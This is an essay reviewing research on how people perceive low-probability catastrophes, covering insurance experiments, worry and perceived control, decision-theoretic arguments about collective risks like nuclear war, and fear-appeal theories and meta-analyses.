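Average payments also don't show that many people would pay nothing. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 0.01 to 0.9. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 0.01, where some people bid zero and others bid much more than the expected loss of four cents. The same split appeared when the researchers raised the loss to $40, and it lasted through 50 rounds.

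In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) sold insurance against large monetary losses with probabilities below 0.01, which is itself high compared with the chance of an asteroid impact. They gave some participants exact probabilities and others ambiguous ones. In both cases, many people would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous, fewer people paid nothing and the rest paid more. Multiplying the ambiguous probability by 1,000 had almost no effect on what people would pay.

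If the effect of ambiguity carries over from money to lives, people should be less likely to dismiss nuclear war, whose probability nobody can calculate, than a hazard with published odds. That is a large assumption, because losing money is much simpler to think about than a war.

The people who pay nothing seem to round the risk down to zero. Sunstein cites a study in which 90 percent of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in a crash was 0.00000025 per trip, or one in four million. But someone who makes two trips a day for fifty years makes 36,500 trips, and the chance adds up to about one in 110. Whether people treat a risk as zero can therefore depend on the period they consider.

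Treating a very small risk as zero is often reasonable for one person but not for a government. A risk of one in 500,000 is hardly worth an individual's attention, but among 200 million people it amounts to 400 expected deaths. Officials can more easily overlook the expected deaths from rare catastrophes, because the deaths come all at once or not at all, and in most years there are none. Organizations can make the same mistake. According to *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012), chemical companies thought an accident like the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, was so improbable that they ignored it.

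Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, proposed that people ignore rare events because finding out how likely they are takes time and effort. That is plausible for a homeowner who has never looked up a flood map. But it cannot explain everyone who refuses insurance, because many people in Schade's experiment paid nothing for it even when the researchers told them the exact probability.

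The split is also a problem for prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, which holds that people give small probabilities more weight than they deserve. In *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (2009), al-Nowaihi and Dhami showed that under the usual formulas for this weight, people would insure fully against any sufficiently improbable loss, even at an unfair price. Since many people do not, they concluded that people exaggerate low probabilities but ignore extremely low ones. The threshold presumably varies from person to person, so the same probability could count as zero for one person and as large for another.

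Not every experiment finds a split. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, an online experiment about hurricanes, 63 percent of participants made choices consistent with standard economic theory. The participants knew the probability and size of the loss, though, and both stayed the same throughout. In *Insurance decisions for low-probability losses*, people bought more insurance against less likely losses, the opposite of what would happen if they rounded small chances down to zero.

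Behavioral Scientist's *Thinking Realistically About Disaster Risk* reports that only around 20 percent of the homeowners hit most directly by Hurricanes Sandy and Harvey had flood insurance. Some of the uninsured may have thought a flood was too unlikely to matter, but others may have expected the government to compensate them. Those who expected compensation were relying on proxy control over their losses, so their lack of insurance isn't evidence that they thought the risk was zero.

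### Worry and the wish for action

Schade and colleagues found that when the odds were ambiguous, what people would pay depended far more on how worried they were than on their own probability estimates. An earlier paper on this research, *Low-probability insurance decisions* (Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas, 2002), found that whether someone paid nothing or far too much was related to how concerned they were, but not to how probable they judged the loss to be. This is the best evidence that people who respond in opposite ways to the same small risk differ more in feeling than in belief. But it comes from comparing people, so it can't show that making someone worry would make them pay.

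Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther found that worry matters for public priorities as well as for insurance. In *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, their survey of risk experts and nonexperts, worry largely explained who wanted more action. Worry and judged probability together largely explained which risks each person most wanted someone to reduce. The experts gave lower probabilities than the nonexperts. In the two groups combined, people who believed that experts understood a risk worried about it more and gave it a higher priority. People may take a danger more seriously once they think someone has studied it, though one might expect poorly understood risks to be more frightening.

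In this study, worry depended heavily on judged probability, whereas in Schade's experiments probability mattered little. The results may differ because the studies covered different kinds of risk. People can usually tell a common danger from a rare one, and that difference may be large enough to affect how much they worry. When all the risks are tiny, people may not feel any difference between them.

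Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther replicated the main findings with 91 more nonexperts. They interviewed 42 of them about what made them worry, how they protected themselves, and how they felt about government versus personal control. Interviews with so few people can show the reasons people give, but not whether beliefs about control determine who worries.

### "Awful" and "unlikely"

In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, Peter Sandman (2016) offers an explanation of why people go to extremes. He has spent more than forty years advising companies, public agencies and campaigners on how to talk about risk, and he acknowledges that clients pay him to raise or lower public alarm. He was commenting on a report by the Global Priorities Project, a research group, which claimed that human extinction was over five times likelier than a road accident to kill an ordinary person. The group had taken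 its figure of a 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction from a British review of climate economics, which had only assumed it for its calculations. The group later admitted the mistake, but Sandman thought even a sound number would have persuaded few people.

Sandman argues that when a danger is both awful and unlikely, its awfulness is a reason to take precautions and its unlikelihood is a reason not to bother. People find this combination uncomfortable, so they focus on one fact and play down the other. Which one they focus on depends mostly on what Sandman calls outrage, meaning how upsetting a situation is, regardless of how much harm it is likely to do. Suppose one hazard kills 50 scattered people every year, and another has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighborhood of 5,000 within a decade. Both have an expected toll of 50 deaths a year, but people will probably tolerate the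 scattered deaths and not the threat to the neighborhood.

By this reasoning, people should be very upset about human extinction. Sandman thinks they mostly are not, partly because they assume a disaster bigger than any they have heard of must be nearly impossible. He suggests it may be harder to worry people about a pandemic that would kill billions than about one that would kill millions. Researchers could easily test this, but he presents no test.

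Experimental evidence supports his broader point about outrage. Sunstein describes a study by Sandman, Neil Weinstein and William Hallman that compared radiation from nuclear waste, which other people impose, with radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in basements. Participants reacted the same way to nuclear waste whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in a million. Outrage had nearly as much effect on their answers as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. But according to *High Stakes Decision Making*, many residents of places being considered for nuclear waste facilities dismiss the risk as negligible.

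Sandman and Sunstein disagree about how to influence undecided people. Sunstein advises a government that wants more concern about a real danger to describe the worst case and leave out the statistics. Sandman thinks this can backfire with people who feel torn, because they respond with whichever side the speaker neglects. If a speaker tells them how terrible an asteroid impact would be, they remind themselves how improbable it is. To alarm them, he would stress the low odds and let them remind themselves how terrible the impact would be. Some evidence supports Sunstein, since people's concern about a remote risk tends to rise when they discuss it, even if most of what they hear is reassuring. Sandman bases his advice on his own practice and limits it to ambivalent people.

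In Sandman's account, a lack of control can either raise or lower concern. He thinks control by others increases outrage, much as lack of control goes with dread risk. But he also thinks that people who believe nothing can be done may stop worrying, either because worry seems pointless or because they cannot bear it. The insurance experiments do not show which effect is stronger, since everyone in them could protect their money by paying. People still divided into those who paid nothing and those who paid a great deal, so having an effective way to act is not enough to make people take a small risk seriously. Catastrophes differ because many people doubt that they, or anyone, can do anything useful. It is unclear whether that doubt makes people more likely to dismiss a tiny chance of disaster or to dread it.

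## When feeling able to act goes with more worry

In the winter of 2004, interviewers telephoned 1,503 Canadian adults and asked how much control they had over five hazards and how much they worried about each. Lee, Lemyre and Krewski (2010), in *A Multi-Method, Multi-Hazard Approach to Explore the Uniqueness of Terrorism Risk Perceptions*, expected people who felt more control over a hazard to worry less about it. For terrorism and climate change, they found that people who felt more control worried more.

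The other three hazards were motor vehicles, cell phones and recreational physical activity. Respondents rated each hazard from 1 to 4 on how much personal control they had over its risks, how much it threatened their own health, how much uncertainty surrounded it and how much they worried about it. For terrorism, the wording left unclear whether control meant avoiding an attack, helping to prevent one or surviving one.

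For each hazard, Lee and colleagues then estimated how worry varied with control among people of the same age and sex who perceived the same threat and uncertainty. The last column of the table gives the standardized coefficient, which is how many standard deviations higher or lower worry is when control is one standard deviation higher. The coefficients for cars and physical recreation are not statistically significant.

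| Hazard | Average control | Average threat | Average worry | Coefficient of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 1.43 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.08 |
| Climate change | 1.81 | 2.37 | 2.18 | 0.08 |
| Motor vehicles | 2.65 | 2.64 | 2.50 | 0.03 |
| Cell phones | 2.82 | 1.65 | 1.71 | −0.07 |
| Physical recreation | 3.18 | 1.81 | 1.83 | −0.02 |

These links are weak. Someone who gave the highest rating for control over terrorism would worry, on average, about 0.3 points more on the four-point scale than a similar person who gave the lowest. Perceived threat from terrorism was linked to worry nearly five times as strongly (0.38). Differences in perceived control accounted for less than one percent of the differences in worry.

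Chance is still an unlikely explanation. If control and worry about terrorism were unrelated, a survey of this size would produce a coefficient as large as 0.08 less than once in a thousand tries, and the same is true of climate change. If the links came from some people giving high ratings to everything, the coefficient for every hazard would have been pushed up, but the one for cell phones was negative. Asking only one question about each belief probably made the links look weaker than they are, because careless answers weaken the measured relationship. The more serious problem is the response rate of 12.7 percent, since people who will talk to a stranger about health risks for half an hour may differ from those who hang up.

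Across the five hazards, however, average worry followed average threat almost exactly (a correlation of 0.98) and was nearly unrelated to average control (−0.17). Respondents felt less control over terrorism than over any other hazard, but it ranked only third for worry because few thought it threatened them. In interviews at about the same time, several Canadians said that their country had a friendly image abroad or that nothing had ever happened there. The more familiar pattern appeared in *Investigating awareness, fear and control associated with norovirus and other pathogens*, where 806 people compared 16 risks and felt less control over the ones they feared more, such as dementia and terrorist attacks.

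### Avoiding an attack and coping with one

Two earlier surveys about terrorism, both from Israel during the second Palestinian uprising, seem to conflict. *‘If I don't get blown up...’* (Klar, Zakay and Sharvit, 2002) reports a nationwide survey in which, by Lee and colleagues' account, people who thought they could reduce their own chances of becoming a victim worried more. But *Exposure to Terrorism, Stress-Related Mental Health Symptoms, and Coping Behaviors* (Bleich, Gelkopf and Solomon, 2003) found no significant link between control and distress among 512 Israelis in the spring of 2002, after 19 months of attacks.

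The two surveys measured different things. In the second, the closest question to one about control was how well people would know what to do if they were caught in an attack. That measures self-efficacy in surviving an attack, whereas the people in Klar's sample judged whether they could avoid one. The second survey's main outcome was also a count of stress symptoms, such as reliving an attack or feeling constantly on edge, which is quite different from worry.

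In the spring of 2002, three-quarters of the respondents thought they would know what to do, but 60 percent said they had little sense of safety. Bleich, Gelkopf and colleagues (2006), in *Mental health and resiliency following 44 months of terrorism*, put most of the same questions to 501 other Israelis two years later. Again about three-quarters felt able to cope, while almost half felt that their lives were in danger. The researchers tested self-efficacy as a predictor of stress symptoms, but their final models included only a sense of safety and not self-efficacy. Knowing what to do in an attack evidently does little to make people feel safe from one.

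Lee and colleagues proposed a similar distinction to explain their results. They thought their question had measured how much people felt they could affect the probability of harm, and that believing they could manage the consequences might be more comforting. They pointed to research after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, in which people who felt able to cope with its effects were less distressed. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from these surveys, because the ones that asked about coping measured distress, while the ones that asked about avoiding harm measured worry.

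### Does worry come first?

Worry may produce a sense of control. People who worry about a danger may do something about it and feel more control as a result. Frightened people may also come to believe that a danger can be reduced because they want to believe it, which psychologists call motivated control.

Most of the evidence concerns climate change. *Evidence for motivated control* (2015) starts from the finding that people who feel more able to combat climate change also feel more threatened by it, a link its subtitle calls paradoxical. *Evidence for motivated control?* (2025) extends the idea by proposing that when distressed people come to feel more able to act, that feeling encourages them to do so.

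Surveys that follow people over time offer some evidence of whether concern or the feeling of being able to act comes first. Milfont (2012), in *The Interplay Between Knowledge, Perceived Efficacy, and Concern About Global Warming*, surveyed 269 New Zealanders three times over a year. Knowing more about climate change could make people more concerned, and that concern in turn led to a greater sense that they could do something about it (efficacy). *Does Knowledge about Climate Change Predict Concern* treated efficacy as a possible cause and found that it consistently predicted concern in samples of 269 and 452 New Zealanders. Both findings could be right, since concern and efficacy may strengthen each other, and one year is a short time in which to separate the two effects.

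Other evidence counts against the idea that worry comes first. In one experiment in *How Does COVID-19 Risk Perception Affect Sense of Control*, researchers led some of their 180 participants to see the disease as a greater risk. Those participants then reported less control than the others (5.02 against 5.44), a moderate difference. An alarming message might make people feel helpless at first and determined only later, in which case a single session would end too soon to show the change.

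Most participants in Klar and colleagues' study had changed their behavior or taken precautions against terrorism. If taking action makes people feel in control, those who took more precautions should have felt more in control. But the only belief about the risk that was related to taking precautions was how vulnerable people felt, and most participants doubted that their precautions worked. People may find it easier to believe that their efforts against climate change work, since each is known to help a little, than to believe that avoiding buses has protected them from an attack.

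Feeling in control may also calm people. In *Perceptions of personal and public risk*, a study of the COVID-19 crisis, a stronger sense of control predicted lower anxiety better than anything else the researchers measured, including perceived risk. The Beijing survey, in which worry rose very slightly with perceived individual control, measured worry about the disease itself, whereas the anxiety questionnaire measured how people felt in general. People may be calmer because they feel in charge of their lives, yet think about the virus more often because they believe that doing so helps.

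### Powerless people who do not worry

Another possibility is that people who feel powerless are frightened but hide it, even from themselves. Defensive avoidance means reducing fear by denying a danger or not thinking about it. Models of fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger to persuade people to act, predict defensive avoidance among people who doubt they can protect themselves.

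If people who feel powerless deny a danger, they should report less threat as well as less worry. Lee and colleagues' data fit this. Canadians who felt less control over terrorism and climate change also saw less threat from them, though the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.10. For cars and cell phones, people who felt less control saw slightly more threat. But people with no interest in terrorism would also give low ratings for threat, worry and control, without denying anything.

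Denial explains the Israeli surveys less well. Most people in Klar's sample doubted their own precautions, and most people in the 2002 survey said they felt unsafe. Perhaps people can avoid thinking about a danger only when it is far away. Someone in Winnipeg could go for months without having to think about terrorism, while Israelis passed armed guards on their way into restaurants.

People also differ in how much it bothers them to lack control. In *Validation of the Turkish Fear of War Scale (FOWARS)*, people who could tolerate uncontrollable situations were less afraid of war. Two people who are equally sure that they cannot prevent a war may therefore feel differently about it, and the calmer one is not necessarily suppressing worry. To detect suppressed worry, researchers would have to look for signs that people don't report, such as switching off the news when it covers the threat,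 and none of these surveys did so.

### When one person's action makes no difference

The remaining explanation is that worry is useful only when it can lead to action. Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War?*, used decision theory to explain why so few people tried to prevent a war that many thought likely and everyone knew would be terrible. They traced the inaction to a sense that one person's actions don't matter.

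Suppose that a woman's total loss from a war would be L. The chance of war is p if she does nothing and p − d if she joins a campaign, on which she would spend c in time and money. Her expected loss is p × L if she does nothing and (p − d) × L + c if she campaigns, so campaigning is worthwhile only if d × L is greater than c.

This condition no longer includes p, the probability of war. She may think war very likely, but if she believes that d is zero, she has no reason to campaign. Raising her estimate of L doesn't help either, because zero times any loss is zero. This is why Fuld and Nevin concluded that teaching people about the nuclear threat was unlikely to work without also giving them a sense of personal efficacy. In practice, response efficacy is the belief that matters most here.

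They also argued that people who think acting would make no difference may fail to recognize real threats. Someone with a storm cellar has a reason to learn which tornado warnings are serious, because misjudging one could mean a wasted hour underground or death. A neighbor with nowhere to shelter gains nothing from learning this, because he will do the same thing either way. Similarly, a citizen who feels unable to influence a nuclear crisis has little reason to work out how dangerous it is.

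This argument needs repeated testing, which it has had little chance to get. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, screened 18,505 records and found 256 articles on that subject published since the end of the Cold War. They saw renewed interest, but only some movement from scattered, one-off studies toward a coherent field.

### A worked example with invented numbers

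In this example, which uses invented numbers, the answer depends heavily on whose lives a person counts. Danger A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a particular woman each year, and she can halve that chance by taking precautions. Danger B has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone on Earth each year, and anything she does will reduce that chance by one billionth of its original value.

| | Danger A | Danger B |
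|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Share of the chance that she can remove | one half | one billionth |
| Reduction in her own chance of dying | 0.0005 | 0.00000000001 |
| Lives at stake | 1 | 8 billion |
| Expected lives saved per year | 0.0005 | 0.08 |

Danger B is ten times as likely to kill her, but her effort lowers her own risk of death 50 million times as much when she spends it on danger A. If she cares only about her own survival, she should attend to danger A. If she would pay $10 million to avoid certain death and values smaller reductions in risk in proportion, the precautions against danger A are worth $5,000 a year to her, and her contribution against danger B is worth a hundredth of a cent.

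If she counts all 8 billion lives equally, her effort against danger B saves 0.08 expected lives a year, 160 times as many as her precautions against danger A. She would still favor working on danger B if she cared about strangers only one percent as much as about herself, since the break-even point is 1/160, or if she cared only about her compatriots and her country had more than 50 million people.

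The weak point of this calculation is the one-in-a-billion figure. Nobody knows how much one person's efforts reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand would reverse the result. A treaty either passes or fails, so one more signature usually makes no difference but very occasionally decides the outcome. If danger B doesn't happen this year, she also won't know whether her efforts helped prevent it, whereas someone who locks her door may find scratches around the lock that show someone tried to break in.

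If worry exists to make people deal with problems, it should be most common where they can act and their actions affect something they care about, even though nobody decides how much to worry by doing calculations like these.

The Canadian survey's results for cars do not fit this idea well. Drivers can do a great deal to protect themselves, yet drivers who felt more control did not worry significantly more. Perhaps this is because a person who drives slowly and wears a seat belt has already done most of what worry could prompt him to do. If so, worry should be greatest at a moderate level of control, where people can take precautions but have not yet done so. The coefficients in the table roughly fit this prediction. Where average control was low, people who felt more control worried more, and where it was higher, they worried no more or slightly less.

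Five hazards are too few to establish a curve like that, and there is a simpler explanation. Terrorism and climate change are political issues, while cars, phones and exercise mostly aren't. When Lee and colleagues asked for the first word or image that each hazard brought to mind, 17.8 percent of the answers about terrorism concerned politics, such as leaders, conflicts and governments. A few of the answers about climate change did too, but none of those about the other three hazards did. People who follow politics may both worry more about such issues and feel more able to influence them. Antinuclear activists would be the extreme case. The survey did not ask about interest in politics, so it can't separate this explanation from the others.

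### Risks that people cannot control and effort in general

Feeling powerless may also affect how people deal with dangers they *can* control. Perceived uncontrollable mortality risk is the part of their risk of death that people believe no effort can remove. Researchers measure it by asking people for their percentage chance of reaching the average life expectancy if they make the maximum effort to look after their health, then subtracting the answer from 100.

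Most of the benefits of healthy habits come late in life, so people who expect to die before then have less to gain from them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that regular exercise would add ten years to the life of anyone who reaches old age. A man who thinks he has a 10 percent chance of dying earlier from something beyond his control can expect nine extra years from exercising. If he thinks the chance is 50 percent, he can expect only five for the same effort.

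In *Objective risk exposure, perceived uncontrollable mortality risk, and health behaviors*, Isch, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction in a representative sample of 915 Americans. People who thought they faced a higher risk of death from things they couldn't control were less likely to look after their health. Their answers about this risk were fairly stable over four months (a correlation of 0.7) and reflected the risks they really faced, so they were not simply expressing a passing mood. The study can't show that the belief caused the neglect, since people in poor health may give up on exercise and also expect to die early.

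The evidence doesn't show that fear of nuclear war makes people careless about their health. Isch and colleagues found that beliefs about disease drove the sense of uncontrollable risk. In May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, 1,463 British adults rated how far they could control their own risk of dying from each of 20 causes. They rated their control lowest for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at 12 out of 100. But those who felt less control over particular causes of death saw only slightly more uncontrollable risk overall.

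### The drop in the bucket

In the worked example, a woman who counts every life should work against danger B. Experiments on charity suggest that many people who care about strangers would not, because they focus on how much of the problem would remain.

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found that people thought a measure that would save a fixed number of lives was more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. They also asked how many lives a $10 million medical research grant would have to save to be worthwhile. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 if it killed 290,000. Someone who valued each life equally would have given the same number for both diseases.

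People who help a child usually get a warm glow from it. *Pseudoinefficacy* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2015) reports a series of experiments in which this glow was weaker when people also knew of other children they could not help. The researchers called this discouragement non-rational because the gift did the first child just as much good, and they named it pseudoinefficacy, meaning a false sense of being ineffective.

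By the standard of Fetherstonhaugh's participants, action against danger B looks hopeless because it removes only a billionth of the danger. Someone who judges by that proportion will ignore danger B, as a selfish person would, even if she cares about everyone it would kill. The people in these experiments gave money or judged programs, and nobody asked how much they worried, so it is a guess that the same discouragement makes people think less about a global catastrophe.

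If people do judge by proportion, it matters whether they see their effort as their own or as part of a group's. If a hundred million people in a campaign each removed one billionth of danger B, together they would remove a tenth of it. Someone who thought her own contribution pointless might gladly join such a campaign, even though her share would be the same.

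## How fear and the belief that one can act combine

Since the 1950s, psychologists have run experiments on what people do after a message frightens them. Most of the messages are about dangers to individuals, such as smoking, tooth decay and disease. These experiments have an advantage over surveys of worry because the researchers decide who gets the frightening message and who also hears about a remedy. Two theories from this work hold that a threat moves people to protect themselves only if they think they can, but only one explains how people deal with their fear when they think they can't.

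### Protection motivation theory

Rogers (1975) proposed that a fear appeal makes people judge how bad an event would be, how likely it is, and how well the recommended action would protect them. Together these judgments produce protection motivation, the wish to protect oneself. He treated his theory as a special case of expectancy-value theory, in which, as *Protection Motivation Theory* explains, motivation is the product of how much people value an outcome and how strongly they expect it, so it falls to zero if either one is zero. By the same logic, someone who thinks an illness is deadly and almost certain to strike, but believes the vaccine is useless, has no motivation to get vaccinated. Fuld and Nevin's argument about campaigning against nuclear war has the same structure.

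Rogers's three judgments did not include whether people believe they can take the protective action. A smoker may be sure that quitting would save him and equally sure that he can't quit. In *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, Maddux and Rogers (1983) had 153 undergraduate smokers read invented essays that varied in how probable and how serious they made the health risks sound, how effective they made quitting sound, and how far they encouraged students to think they could quit. Students' belief that they could quit, called self-efficacy, had its own effect on their intentions, and it became the fourth part of the theory.

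In the revised theory, people make two appraisals. In the threat appraisal, they weigh the severity of the danger and their vulnerability to it against the rewards of carrying on as before, such as the pleasure of smoking. In the coping appraisal, they weigh their belief that an action works (response efficacy) and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy) against its drawbacks, such as withdrawal symptoms. A woman in an epidemic may feel vulnerable and believe that staying at home works, yet go out because she can't afford to lose her pay. Sick pay might help her stay at home, but a more frightening message would not.

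An asteroid impact would be extremely severe, but any one person's vulnerability in a given year is tiny, and individuals can do almost nothing to protect themselves. Both appraisals are therefore low, so the theory predicts that people will do nothing about asteroids. It does not explain what happens to any fear they have.

### The extended parallel process model

Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, made fear the center of a new theory, the extended parallel process model. It builds on the psychologist Howard Leventhal's 1970 distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it. People control a danger by doing something about it, but they can also control their fear by changing what they think about, which leaves the danger as it was.

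According to Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, people first judge how severe a threat is and how susceptible they are to it. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and do nothing. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether they can avert it. Someone who believes she can prevent skin cancer with sunscreen will buy some, while someone who believes it is too late for her will try not to think about the disease. The perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they act or manage their fear.

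Defensive avoidance is an older idea than Witte's model. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described it in 1953 as failing to remember the frightening message, losing interest in the subject, or denying or playing down the threat. Lifton's psychic numbing is a related idea about nuclear weapons. Witte's model also includes reactance, in which people get angry with whoever is warning them and dismiss the warning as manipulation.

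Radon in homes is an example of low perceived threat. In 1988 the American government advised 80 million households to test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, so efficacy should have been high, but few people responded because most assumed their own homes were safe. People who thought radon was probably a serious problem in their home were more inclined to test.

Witte uses the term "critical point" for the moment when perceived threat overtakes perceived efficacy. A smoker who is moderately confident that he can quit should become more determined as warnings get stronger, until the threat seems greater than his ability to deal with it. He would then be expected to give up and stop listening. A smoker who is sure she can quit never reaches that point, while one who is sure he can't reaches it at once. The same warning could therefore encourage one smoker and put off another.

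### Subtracting threat from efficacy

Witte offered a way to tell which people are controlling the danger and which are controlling their fear. The researcher subtracts the total of each person's threat ratings from the total of their efficacy ratings. A person with a positive result is expected to act, and a person with a negative result is expected to avoid the subject. Witte illustrated the method with two imaginary respondents who rate the threat of AIDS and the efficacy of condoms from 1 to 7.

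| | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|
| Own susceptibility to AIDS (two questions) | 6, 5 | 6, 5 |
| Severity of AIDS (two questions) | 7, 4 | 7, 4 |
| **Total threat** | **22** | **22** |
| Whether condoms work (two questions) | 2, 1 | 6, 5 |
| Whether the respondent can use them (two questions) | 3, 1 | 7, 5 |
| **Total efficacy** | **7** | **23** |
| Efficacy minus threat | −15 | +1 |

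Both respondents see the same threat, but the model predicts that A will deny the danger or avoid thinking about it and that B will use condoms.

With real data, Witte first standardizes the totals, expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below the sample's average. This can reverse a prediction even though the person's beliefs haven't changed. For example, if a sample averages 18 on threat, with a standard deviation of 4, and 24 on efficacy, with a standard deviation of 3, Respondent B is 1 standard deviation above average on threat and 0.33 below on efficacy. His score is then −1.33, and the prediction changes from action to avoidance. Because the method compares people with each other, it will put roughly half of almost any sample in the avoiding group. The two groups had 20 and 19 people in one of Witte's pilot studies and 78 and 67 in the other.

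Subtracting the threat total from the efficacy total also discards the level of threat, which is decisive in the model. Someone with a threat total of 5 and an efficacy total of 20 scores +15, although the model predicts that a person who sees so little threat will do nothing.

The most serious problem is that the method relies on people to report the threat that they are supposedly denying. If respondent A persuades himself that AIDS is no danger to him, his threat total might fall from 22 to 6. His efficacy total would still be 7, so his score would rise from −15 to +1, the same as B's, and he would appear to be dealing with the danger.

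The pilot studies tested the method on 40 and 146 students who had read a message about AIDS prevention. The two groups differed in the direction Witte predicted on nine of ten comparisons, but only three of the differences were statistically significant. In the larger study, students with positive scores had more favorable attitudes toward condoms (5.59 against 5.08), but their intentions to use them were almost identical (5.68 against 5.64). Witte called these results preliminary. We would also expect them without any fear control, because people who believe that condoms work and are easy to use will probably like them more.

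### Does fear without efficacy backfire?

The claim that fear appeals need efficacy has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, frightening people without giving them a remedy makes them less likely to protect themselves than if nobody had frightened them. In the weak version, it still helps, but less than frightening them and giving them a remedy. The difference matters for warnings about catastrophes, because there is often no remedy to offer.

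Researchers have tried to settle the question with meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Most report d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. A d of 0.29, for example, means that the average person in the higher-scoring group scored above about 61 percent of the other group.

Witte and Mike Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones, and that strong fear combined with a high-efficacy message changed behavior most. Strong fear with a low-efficacy message produced the most defensive responses. People can become more defensive and still be no less likely to act than people who saw no message, so this isn't quite evidence that such messages backfire.

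The best evidence for the strong version comes from *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), which included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behavior rather than intentions. Threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behavior only when threat was high (d = 0.71). According to *Reactions to threatening health messages* (2012), the analysis also found that threat had a negative effect when efficacy was low, though this just missed statistical significance.

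Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, reached the opposite conclusion from a much larger collection of 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction (d = 0.29). The effect was 0.43 in the 92 samples whose messages included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 in the 154 whose messages did not. Because the effect was positive even without such a statement, they rejected the strong version and accepted the weak one. They also looked for kinds of message, behavior or audience for which fear appeals backfired, and found none. The closest was a group of 18 samples whose messages mentioned death and asked people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem, such as tanning. The average effect there was −0.11, which was not distinguishable from zero.

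The evidence on both sides has weaknesses. Six studies are very few, and a result that just misses significance could easily be due to chance. The larger analysis sorted messages by whether they contained a statement about efficacy, not by whether people felt able to act. Young adults who see a warning about tetanus already know they can get an injection, so leaving out the efficacy statement does not make them powerless. Studies with and without efficacy statements may also differ in other ways, as Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge.

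A fairer test compares people within the same experiment. By a rough count, Tannenbaum and colleagues' table of results has separate figures for low- and high-efficacy versions of 13 experiments. In 11 of the 13, the frightening message worked better in the high-efficacy version. In 8 of them, the frightening message with low efficacy did worse than the comparison message, though often by a trivial amount. The worst result, −0.60, came from only 22 people. Weighted by number of participants, the 13 low-efficacy results average about 0.1. Frightening people who feel unable to act therefore seems to achieve very little on average, and these experiments don't reliably show that it does harm.

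Averages can hide people who do react badly. *Reactions to threatening health messages* describes two experiments by Brown and colleagues in which smokers and regular drinkers read booklets with either very distressing or milder pictures. Smokers who saw a cancerous jaw and a gangrenous foot afterward rated their own risk lower than smokers who saw the milder pictures. Among the drinkers, only those who tended toward denial and already had more problems with alcohol reacted this way. When 93 students guessed how the smokers and drinkers had responded, they expected the distressing booklets to raise perceived risk. Most guessed again a week later, after reading the real results and an explanation, and their answers barely changed. Campaigners may therefore overestimate fear appeals because denial is hard to imagine without experiencing it.

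The argument resumed in 2018 over smokers. *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* summarizes critics led by Gerjo Kok as claiming that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals working without high self-efficacy, and that smokers have little confidence that they can quit. Its author defended fear appeals. By then the disagreement was narrower than its tone suggested, since both sides wanted warnings to include advice on how to cope. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review of six meta-analyses by some of the critics, concluded that information about coping, especially about self-efficacy, does more to promote protective action than information about the threat.

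Messages meant to raise people's sense of efficacy can have little effect. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* reports an experiment with roughly 370 participants. The high-efficacy article raised self-efficacy only a little (6.02 against 5.75) and did not change response efficacy. The more threatening article raised perceived threat slightly, but intentions to take precautions stayed the same. People who had read about the virus for months probably had firm views that one article could not shift.

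### What avoidance does to reports of worry

If Witte is right, people who report little worry in a survey will include both those who think the danger is trivial and those so frightened by it that they have stopped thinking about it. People who feel powerless would therefore look calm, as some of the Canadians in Lee and colleagues' survey may have done. As the threat grew, reported worry would rise steadily among people who feel able to act, but rise and then fall among people who don't.

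Fear-appeal research has done little to test this. Researchers measured fear in only 71 of the 248 samples analyzed by Tannenbaum and colleagues, mostly to check that the message had been frightening. In those samples, the messages had a large effect on fear (d = 1.00). Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, also found that messages about dangerous driving made people much more afraid (r = 0.64). Yet in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, messages about driving safety barely changed attitudes, intentions and behavior (d = 0.11, not distinguishable from zero).

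Asking people whether they are avoiding a subject does not work well either because, as Witte points out, people who are avoiding a threat won't know it. Witte's questionnaire instead asked whether readers' first instinct had been to want to protect themselves from AIDS, and counted "no" as avoidance. People who didn't care about AIDS would also answer "no". Witte checked these answers against a memory test and a task in which people listed their thoughts. Poor memory for a frightening message is a better sign of avoidance, though bored people forget messages too.

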